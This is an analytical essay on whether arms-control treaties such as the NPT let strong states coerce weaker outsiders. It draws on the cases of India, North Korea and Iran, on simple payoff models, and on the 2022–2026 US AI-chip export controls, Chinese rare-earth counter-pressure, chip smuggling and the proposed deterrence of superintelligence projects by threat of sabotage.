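India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, prompted the main exporters of nuclear technology to coordinate their controls, first as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In May 1998 India tested again, this time openly as part of a weapons programme, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The prospect of the CTBT may have led India to test sooner, because it could expect worse consequences for testing later.

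The United States and Japan imposed economic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests. American law required sanctions against any state that exploded a nuclear device, unless the NPT recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state, so a treaty that India had rejected helped determine which countries the United States punished. The Security Council condemned the tests and urged both India and Pakistan to join the NPT and the CTBT "without delay and without conditions", but it imposed no sanctions of its own.

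India joined neither treaty. The United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, when it wanted Indian and Pakistani cooperation. It then came to see India as a partner and a counterweight to China. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with states that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Pakistan asked for similar treatment but did not get it.

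India has both nuclear weapons and much of the nuclear trade that Article IV of the NPT offers to states that give them up. Alvira (2026) argues in *Memo from New York* that India benefits from the treaty even though it is not a party. One likely reason is that the treaty discourages other Asian states from building bombs that India would have to worry about.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In the early 1990s the IAEA found that the country had secretly extracted plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect, and revived it in January 2003. The other parties have never agreed whether it left lawfully.

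The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and not for leaving the NPT. It tightened them after later tests. China and Russia voted for these measures, although China had been North Korea's treaty ally since 1961. In 2022 they vetoed further sanctions. The Council's authority came from the UN Charter, which would have allowed it to order sanctions even if the NPT had not existed.

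This was coercion, or at least attempted coercion, since the Council demanded that North Korea give up its weapons and punished it for refusing. But the Council was responding to a nuclear test, and India, which was also outside the treaty, escaped UN sanctions after its own tests. Being outside the treaty therefore doesn't explain the difference. North Korea had broken a promise not to build nuclear weapons, while India had never made one, and North Korea also had fewer friends. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear plants, though the American government considered doing so in 1994, when the country was still a party to the treaty. An attack would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire and risked a war with China.

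### Iran, a party under attack

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 as a non-nuclear state and has never left. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards duties. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in, as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared Iranian site on the day the attacks began.

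On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions that a 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, and the sanctions took effect again a month later. Iran then cancelled an inspection agreement it had signed in Cairo on 9 September. According to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*, by January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the strikes had not hit, but none of the three main sites that the strikes had hit.

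The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, but the talks held under the memorandum missed their 17 August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Fighting had resumed by then. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in early September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

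On 9 September the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The four Western governments that proposed the resolution said, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the board had a legal duty to report Iran and had postponed doing so for more than a year. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* quotes IAEA director general Rafael Grossi telling the Council on 27 October that the agency could not verify Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Grossi had seen no sign that Iran was rebuilding the bombed sites. Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant.

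Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, called the resolution "coercion dressed as diplomacy". He argued that the attacks had made inspections impossible and that the law of treaties excuses a state in that position. This is plausible for ruined sites under threat of further strikes, but not for every undamaged one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يدق ناقوس الخطر بشأن نووي إيران* reported Grossi as saying that Iran had told the agency it would not cooperate until the political talks progressed. If so, Iran was withholding access partly as a bargaining chip.

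In the spring, members of Iran's parliament introduced an urgent bill to leave the NPT. Ebrahim Rezaei, a parliamentary spokesman, said in the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* that the treaty "has neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes on its facilities. The treaty never promised such protection, and the Security Council's assurances cover only nuclear attacks. But a party has a reasonable complaint if it lets inspectors in and other governments then bomb the inspected plants.

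In September Iran's security chief said a decision on leaving the NPT would depend on American behaviour. On 15 November the foreign ministry said Iran would meet its obligations for as long as it remained a member, according to Sputnik Arabic's *الخارجية الإيرانية* (2026). Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) reported that eight days later the head of parliament's security committee said exit bills were ready to pass as soon as the leadership decided. In early December Iran was still a party, and its foreign minister said talks with Washington remained possible.

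The American pressure on Iran was clearly coercion. President Trump said of the enriched uranium that "they'll either give it to us or we'll take it" (quoted in Gokmen, 2026, *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). It is less clear that the NPT enabled this coercion. Under the treaty, Iran had duties it could breach, inspectors reported on its plants, and the attackers could cite a formal finding. But that finding came on 12 June and can hardly have caused the attack of 13 June, because a bombing campaign takes more than a day to plan. The bombers, the sanctions and the naval blockade did not come from the treaty either. One of the attackers, Israel, has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT.

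### Which states came under pressure?

Staying outside the NPT did not by itself bring pressure on a state. Israel built a bomb outside the treaty and has faced no comparable sanctions. India was penalized for several years and then received an exemption. Exporters did deny outsiders nuclear technology, which made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but the United States was willing to relax those controls for a state it wanted as a partner.

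Weaker parties were more exposed in one respect, because only they had promised to forgo the bomb and accept full inspections, so only they could be found in breach. Israel also bombed reactors in two countries that were parties, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Yet the treaty has more than 180 non-nuclear parties, and most have never faced a threat over it because they did not try to build a bomb. Many of them benefit from the assurance that their neighbours are not building one.

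The lack of a powerful protector explains more. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council, and in October they voted against discussing Iran there, but neither fought for it. Their support could obstruct new UN sanctions but could not stop air strikes. Israel had American backing, and the American government wanted India's friendship. The pattern was similar in 1963, when France and China refused the same treaty. Washington offered France help but considered attacking China for refusing.

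However, Robichaud describes how the United States and the Soviet Union both made their allies give up nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection. A protected state may therefore escape pressure from its enemies but still have to obey its protector. North Korea does not fit the explanation neatly either, since its ally voted to sanction it and its own weapons now deter an attack. Iran had neither a bomb nor an ally willing to fight, so its case cannot show which of the two would have made the difference. Statistical studies can compare many more countries than these few.

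The NPT confirms the objection's claim that a treaty can write inequality into law. The evidence is mixed on whether the treaty helps strong states coerce weak ones. It gave powerful states grounds to act against weaker parties that broke its rules, and a category they could use against outsiders. But these powerful states applied the rules according to their own interests, which is why India could buy uranium while Iran, still a member, was under blockade.

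## How can a treaty add to its members' power over outsiders?

Strong states threatened weak ones long before arms control existed, so critics who say a treaty enables coercion have to show that it adds to its members' power over outsiders. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the same outsider both with and without the treaty. A simple calculation shows what a treaty would have to change to have this effect, and political scientists have looked for evidence that real treaties change it.

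### An outsider's choice

Suppose a state values its weapons programme at 10, and giving it up for nothing in return is worth 0. Without a treaty, the state faces a 50% chance of a penalty of 6, such as sanctions from one great power. The expected penalty is 3, so the state keeps its programme and expects 7. Then the great powers agree on a treaty and act together. The state now faces a 90% chance of a penalty of 12, so keeping the programme is worth 10 − 10.8, or −0.8. Joining is worth 2 because members get some trade and technology, so the state joins.

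The state's government signed voluntarily, and signing was the best choice available, but the state is 5 worse off than it was before the treaty. Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) argues that states can join an arrangement voluntarily and still lose by it, because its founders have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still benefit if the losers stayed out. The losers would prefer the old situation, but they can no longer have it. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Canada already had a free trade agreement with the United States when Mexico negotiated to join them, so Mexico did not have the option of a North America in which no country had special access to the American market. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised this account of why states join, but disagreed with Gruber about why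 such institutions have grown stronger and more numerous.

A trade bloc can hurt outsiders simply by existing, but an outsider usually becomes safer when its neighbours give up weapons. The members of an arms control treaty therefore need some other way to make states worse off for staying out.

In the example, the state joins only if the expected penalty exceeds 8. A penalty of 6 would not be enough even if it were certain, because the state would still keep 4. With a 60% chance of a penalty of 12, the state would still stay out and expect 2.8, which is 4.2 less than before the treaty. A treaty can therefore do an outsider a lot of harm without changing the outsider's behavior.

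### Rivals stop protecting each other's clients

A state under pressure from one great power can often turn to that power's rival for trade, weapons or protection. If the rivals agree not to help that state, a penalty becomes more likely and harder to escape.

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) uses a game-theoretic model (a mathematical account of how governments respond to one another's choices) to explain how the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty worked. It argues that the treaty was both a grand bargain that most states wanted and a cartel that the superpowers imposed, whereas scholars had usually described it as one or the other. Most states preferred giving up the bomb to living in a world with many nuclear powers, but a few wanted it regardless, and the superpowers had to coerce those few. They could do so only because the other states complied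 voluntarily. The superpowers also had to act together, partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against the treaty's history and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. According to the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), both superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to accept the treaty, and refused to support countries that wanted the bomb. The superpowers reached this understanding in private and sometimes disguised it, which is why Coe and Vaynman call it collusion.

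This is good evidence that united great powers have more leverage, but it does not show that the treaty united them. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. In their account, the superpowers changed their minds after France and China became difficult allies, and the treaty followed. The test ban had not produced collusion in 1963, when Khrushchev refused to discuss joint action against China. A treaty may still help preserve collusion, because a common rule makes it easier for each power to notice when the other is helping a client cheat.

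Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, doubts that France and China were the main cause. He thinks the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow worried most about a West German bomb. He also notes that both powers ignored some nuclear programmes when it suited them. In 1967 and 1968 India's criticism of the NPT irritated the Soviet government, which feared that West Germany would follow India's example. But Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. The collusion therefore had large gaps, and an outsider useful to one superpower could escape it.

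Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, studied when 157 countries ratified the NPT, up to 2002. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate at which states joined by 71%, and a long-running rivalry with a neighbour lowered it by 41%. The guarantees also served as bargaining tools. When South Korea wanted to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction in the country and promised to keep its troops there. South Korea dropped the purchase. However, members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, were less likely than other states to join the NPT, and Verdier has no ready explanation for this.

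The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the NPT has depended on.

### Pressure gains legitimacy

A government that punishes another on its own authority risks losing allies and giving neutral states a reason to help the target. But if the target has defied a widely accepted treaty, the government can say it is enforcing a common rule. Robert Johnson suggested in 1964 that treaties might make the world more willing to accept an attack on China's nuclear plants.

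Attacks of this kind are rare, but Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that a history of violent conflict between the two states clearly made this more likely (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). In 2020, another team obtained the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but not the way the cases were chosen.

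Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers. If so, a treaty that makes an attack look more legitimate should not make one much more likely. But the result is an average, and fear of world opinion was one reason American officials hesitated to attack China. Legitimacy probably matters more for sanctions, which often need many governments' help, than for air strikes, which one government can carry out alone.

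A treaty might also acquire authority as it gains members, until the remaining outsiders feel they have to join. Verdier tested this by checking whether states joined faster as membership grew. They did not, and in three of the four versions of the analysis they joined slightly more slowly. This may be because the states that were easiest to persuade had already joined.

### Suppliers act together

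If one supplier refuses to sell to an outsider, the outsider can try another. Each supplier therefore has a reason to keep selling, since refusing may only hand the business to a competitor. A treaty can solve this problem by making all the suppliers refuse together. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, similarly restricts its members' trade with outsiders.

Verdier's model shows what the suppliers gain. It treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer that pays other states to give up the bomb. Each of those states has a local rival. The reward that it needs for joining is

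a = z − c − d

where z measures how intense the rivalry is, c is the cost of building a bomb, and d is the penalty for staying out. If z is 6, c is 2 and d is 1, the state needs a reward of 3. If the nuclear powers raise the penalty to 3, it will join for a reward of 1. Penalties on outsiders therefore also reduce what members receive. A state may get a worse bargain because of a penalty that nobody ever imposes on it.

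The nuclear suppliers demanded more than the treaty required. The NPT originally left a loophole that let outsiders buy nuclear material while accepting inspections at only the plants concerned. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, closed it by demanding inspections of all of an outsider's plants.

The suppliers then split. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell the plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years. Verdier found that from 1977 to 1991 states joined the NPT at half the rate of the years before and after. In the early 1990s the suppliers reunited and tightened their controls, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the states that joined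 the NPT.

The timing fits, but the Cold War ended at about the same time, so the suppliers do not deserve all the credit. Their unity also did not depend on the NPT, since a supplier could help enforce the rules from outside the treaty or undermine them after signing it. Reviews in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015) describe how Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, brought France into the suppliers' group although it was outside the NPT. They also describe how West Germany, which had signed the NPT, resisted American pressure to cancel a 1975 nuclear deal with Brazil, which had not signed.

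A single powerful state can also deny outsiders a great deal by itself. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) studies a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, the record of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan. Sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way. Miller argues that their successes are hard to see because states that depend on the United States for trade or security expect sanctions to hurt them and so never start a programme. The states that do start one have little to lose, so sanctions fail against them. Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

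If Miller is right, coercion can work without anyone imposing a penalty, and a list of sanctions episodes will understate how common it is. But that does not show that the treaty added much to its members' power. The NPT had been in force since 1970, and Miller dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. The power came mainly from American law and other countries' dependence on the United States, though the treaty may have helped Congress decide whom to punish.

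Verdier calls the same years bleak for nonproliferation, because Brazil and Argentina started weapons programmes and several parties to the NPT began to cheat. The two accounts are partly compatible, because American sanctions could deter states that depended on the United States while the divided suppliers helped others.

### An existing lead is frozen

A ban on testing or acquiring a weapon preserves the lead of states that already have it, as China and France complained in 1963. It directly affects weaker parties, because they promise to stay behind.

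An outsider is not bound by the treaty and can keep building weapons. If the members also limit their own weapons, the outsider may even catch up faster. China was free to narrow the gap after 1963, and did. Freezing a lead therefore adds to the members' power over an outsider only if something else slows the outsider down, such as a refusal to sell it equipment.

The value of the lead is also unclear. Mark Bell, in an article reviewed in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, found that after Britain acquired a usable nuclear force in the 1950s, it supported its junior allies more strongly and resisted challenges more firmly and more independently of the United States. If nuclear weapons would give other states similar freedom, a treaty that keeps them from the bomb denies them something valuable. But the reviewers thought the evidence for British independence was thin. Most of it came from the Middle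 East, and Bell did not show that the weapons changed British decisions in particular cases.

### Monitoring shows whom to press

Pressuring other states takes resources, so a great power cannot pressure all of them. Suppose it can penalize five states, and ten refuse to give up their weapons programmes. Each faces a 50% chance of a penalty. If a treaty persuades five of them to stop and inspectors confirm that they have, the great power can concentrate on the remaining five, and each of those can expect a penalty. This may be the main way in which a popular treaty hurts the states outside it. It also fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that the superpowers had the resources for enforcement because so few states held out.

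Verdier's model shows how inspections also reduce the penalties that a treaty needs for members that cheat. If q is the chance that a cheat escapes detection, the penalty has to be

s = (z − c) × q / (1 − q) + d

Good monitoring lets the nuclear powers deter cheating with a much milder threat. With the same numbers as before (z = 6, c = 2 and d = 1), the penalty must be 2 if a cheat has a 20% chance of escaping, and 17 if the chance is 80%.

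Inspectors visit the plants of states that have accepted inspections, so they learn far more about parties than about outsiders. A great power has to use satellites and spies to learn what an outsider is doing, as it would without a treaty. It may also keep quiet about a violation it cannot stop, because publicising the violation could encourage other states to break the rules.

No one has to act when monitoring reveals a violation. Kaplow (2015) points out that most international security institutions have no formal way to punish violators, so individual states decide almost entirely for themselves whether to enforce the rules. A strong state can therefore use monitoring to find out whom to press, but monitoring does not make it treat its friends and enemies alike.

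### When does a treaty leave the outsider better off?

The state in the first example lost 5. Small changes to its situation give different results.

| Situation | Without the treaty | With the treaty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 7 | Joins: 2 | −5 |
| Members get benefits worth 8 instead of 2 | 7 | Joins: 8 | +1 |
| The great powers were already united, with an 80% chance of a penalty of 12 | 0.4 | Joins: 2 | +1.6 |
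| A rival's programme costs the state 6, and the rival joins too | 1 | Joins: 2 | +1 |
| The treaty cuts the chance of a penalty to 20%, and the penalty stays at 6 | 7 | Stays out: 8.8 | +1.8 |

If joining is worth more than 7, the state gains and would have joined without any extra threat. If the great powers were already united, the treaty adds very little pressure and rewards the state for something it was close to doing anyway. The state is still coerced, but the treaty is not to blame.

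The case of the rival is probably the most common in arms control. Without a treaty, the state gets 7 from its own programme and loses 6 because of its neighbour's. The treaty pressures both to stop, and both end up better off. The state gains if it would otherwise have lost more than 5 because of its neighbour's programme. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb quickly and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired one. He hoped a great-power agreement would spare his government the choice.

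The size of the reward also depends on whether the penalties stop when a state complies. If the state in the original example joined but still faced sanctions worth 3, joining would be worth −1, slightly worse than keeping its programme and accepting the penalties. Miller (2019) therefore recommends prompt and meaningful relief for states that agree to a nuclear bargain, and argues that governments should not withhold it over unrelated disputes.

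### How treaties restrain the strong

A treaty can also limit what its strongest members do. The most direct way is to limit their weapons, but the NPT does this only weakly. In the introduction to the 2015 forum, Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took its duty to negotiate disarmament very seriously. The NPT does more to stop nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to friendly states. In the 1950s the United States began sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, sometimes with dangerously little American control over them. The NPT's ban on such transfers protects outsiders as well as parties.

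Agreed procedures can restrain strong states by requiring them to present evidence and wait for a decision before they act, but only if those states do wait. Iran's case before the IAEA did not delay the bombing in 2025.

Treaties also give small states a voice. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* stresses that a treaty system cannot survive or adapt without its members' consent, so strong states have some reason to listen to weaker ones. At the first NPT review conference, in 1975, non-nuclear states harshly criticised the nuclear powers for their lack of progress on disarmament. This could embarrass the superpowers but not force them to disarm. Outsiders usually have even less say, although India had a veto over the CTBT.

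Finally, a treaty can remove a reason to attack. Bas and Coe modelled a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme but cannot see it clearly. Without an agreement, it waits until a bomb seems imminent and then strikes, so it may start a war by mistake if it misjudges the programme's progress. Inspections could reduce that danger by showing that no bomb is near, if the watching state believes the inspectors. Israel did not rely on inspections when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although the plant was supposed to be under regular IAEA inspection. Iraq then started a weapons programme that employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from Western inspectors for nearly a decade.

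## How much pressure can chip-producing states apply without a treaty?

No compute agreement is in force, so current practice shows how much pressure states can apply without one. The United States already uses its own export laws to decide who may buy the most advanced AI chips. China restricts minerals that chipmakers and arms makers need, and some strategists expect rival powers to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage. A treaty would enable coercion only if it gave its members more power than they have now.

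### Who makes the chips

American companies design most advanced AI chips. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips with machines from several countries. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

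No country controls every step of chip production, but a refusal at any one step can stop it. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made goods if American technology went into making them. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how a December 2024 rule extended that claim to more goods and tightened the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States has also persuaded allies to act with it, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own limits on chipmaking equipment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, American and allied equipment controls have held the Chinese manufacturer SMIC at a 7-nanometre process, which TSMC surpassed years ago. These countries have acted together without a treaty, though any of them could change its policy.

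### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. It also limited how Americans could help Chinese chip factories (Caixin, *Export Restriction Timeline*, 2025). A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reinforced these rules to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The rules included no demand that China could meet to regain access to the chips, so they were closer to exclusion than to coercion.

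The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, covered the whole world. It let eighteen close partners buy without a cap and kept the strict controls on China and other states under American arms embargoes. All other countries faced a cap, including India, Singapore and even Poland, a NATO ally. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* puts the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure of chip speed, so each country could buy the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.

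An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If training uses 40% of that, the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap deliver about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, enough for a state to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose in about 14 hours. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than nine months and occupy every chip the cap allowed.

The cap also had exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it. Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could qualify for a full exemption, and other companies could apply for a separate allowance of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. According to The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025), they had to accept American security and human rights standards in return. One analyst told Khaleej Times that the caps were designed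 to push companies into this arrangement. The rule would therefore have constrained a state most if it wanted a large computing industry outside American supervision.

By the baseline test, this was a threat. Before the rule, a Polish company could order as many chips as it could afford, and afterwards it would have had to accept American conditions to keep doing so. The threat was fairly mild, and the US never carried it out. *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (Semafor, 2025) reports that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Foreign partners also protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

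### The rules in December 2026

The United States then loosened its policy towards China and later tightened it again. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The conditions that followed in January included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a limit on Chinese purchases of half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s under that limit. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

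In November 2026 BIS restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule took effect on 19 November and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give companies from China or other embargoed states access to more than 12 million TPP. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

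Sellers also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that about 40 countries were already subject to licensing, and the Commerce Secretary can add more.

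The rule even covers chips that a foreign company already owns. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting them to a Chinese customer above the threshold, its owner needs American permission, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress to change this by law. The rule may therefore be open to legal challenge.

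China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a fair description of a rule that governs what a Malaysian company does with its own chips. "Economic coercion" describes Malaysia's situation better than China's, since Malaysia faces a demand it can meet. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions and blacklisting. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing suggests that Malaysia was trying to avoid harsher measures, although it may have had its own reasons.

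### China's counter-pressure

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes how China has used this position. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for seven of these metals. In October 2025, China added more metals to the list and for the first time claimed control over foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

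Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce later that month, and China suspended the October measures for a year. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China has also suspended until 27 January its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three go into semiconductors and weapons. The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force.

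It is hard to tell how much this leverage has achieved. Trump approved H200 sales weeks after the truce, but Nvidia had lobbied for them for months. The truce did not prevent the November rule. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. A week later, however, the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban. Each government seems able to make the other more cautious, but not to make it give way. Malaysia and Brazil have nothing comparable to threaten the United States with.

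China is also trying to do without American chips. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and its share of the market fell to 34%. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had a 28% share.

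These are counts of chips, and Huawei's chips are much weaker. Even on the generous assumption that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, CFR put their combined computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 is about 200 times Huawei's, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total about 100 times Huawei's. China is making progress, but for some years it will have few chips to offer a country that the United States has cut off.

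Even so, Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China when Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. A threat to cut off a product gives less leverage when the buyer's government is already restricting it. Chinese companies seem more worried than their government, though. Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

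### Smuggling

Some advanced chips reach China illegally. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which chips pass to "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

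Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after someone blocked some inspections of its shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticized Nvidia's controls after hearing from its general counsel the day before. In KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), he compares them to those of a company that makes chips for video games.

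The Indian Express reports a study that found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. But the fingerprints cannot show whether those chips were in China. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Before November it was unclear whether American rules forbade this.

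Huang's admission proves that the controls leak, but not how badly. The leaks give Washington a reason to pressure more countries, because chips could reach China through any country it leaves unsupervised. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would tighten the controls further.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a much harsher kind of pressure. They argue that a state with superintelligence might dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not try to build it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,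 and think that great powers are already more or less in this position. Deterring a state by threatening sabotage would be coercion, whether or not it was justified, and it requires no treaty.

One difficulty is that the threat of sabotage has to outweigh the very large gain a state expects from success. Suppose a project costs 2 and success is worth 10. If sabotage would ruin the project with probability *p*, its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 2, and the state gives it up only if *p* is above 80%. If its leaders think success is worth 100, *p* has to be above 98%. The threat is therefore least effective against the governments that value superintelligence most, unless they also fear losing control of it or expect further punishment.

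In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that the arrangement would be stable. Rivals would need to see one another's projects clearly and be able to disrupt them. Both are probably possible while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but this could change. Security would also have to keep out terrorists while still letting in rival governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. They favour an international halt to frontier AI, which gives them a reason to look for faults in the alternatives, but the security problem does not depend on that preference.

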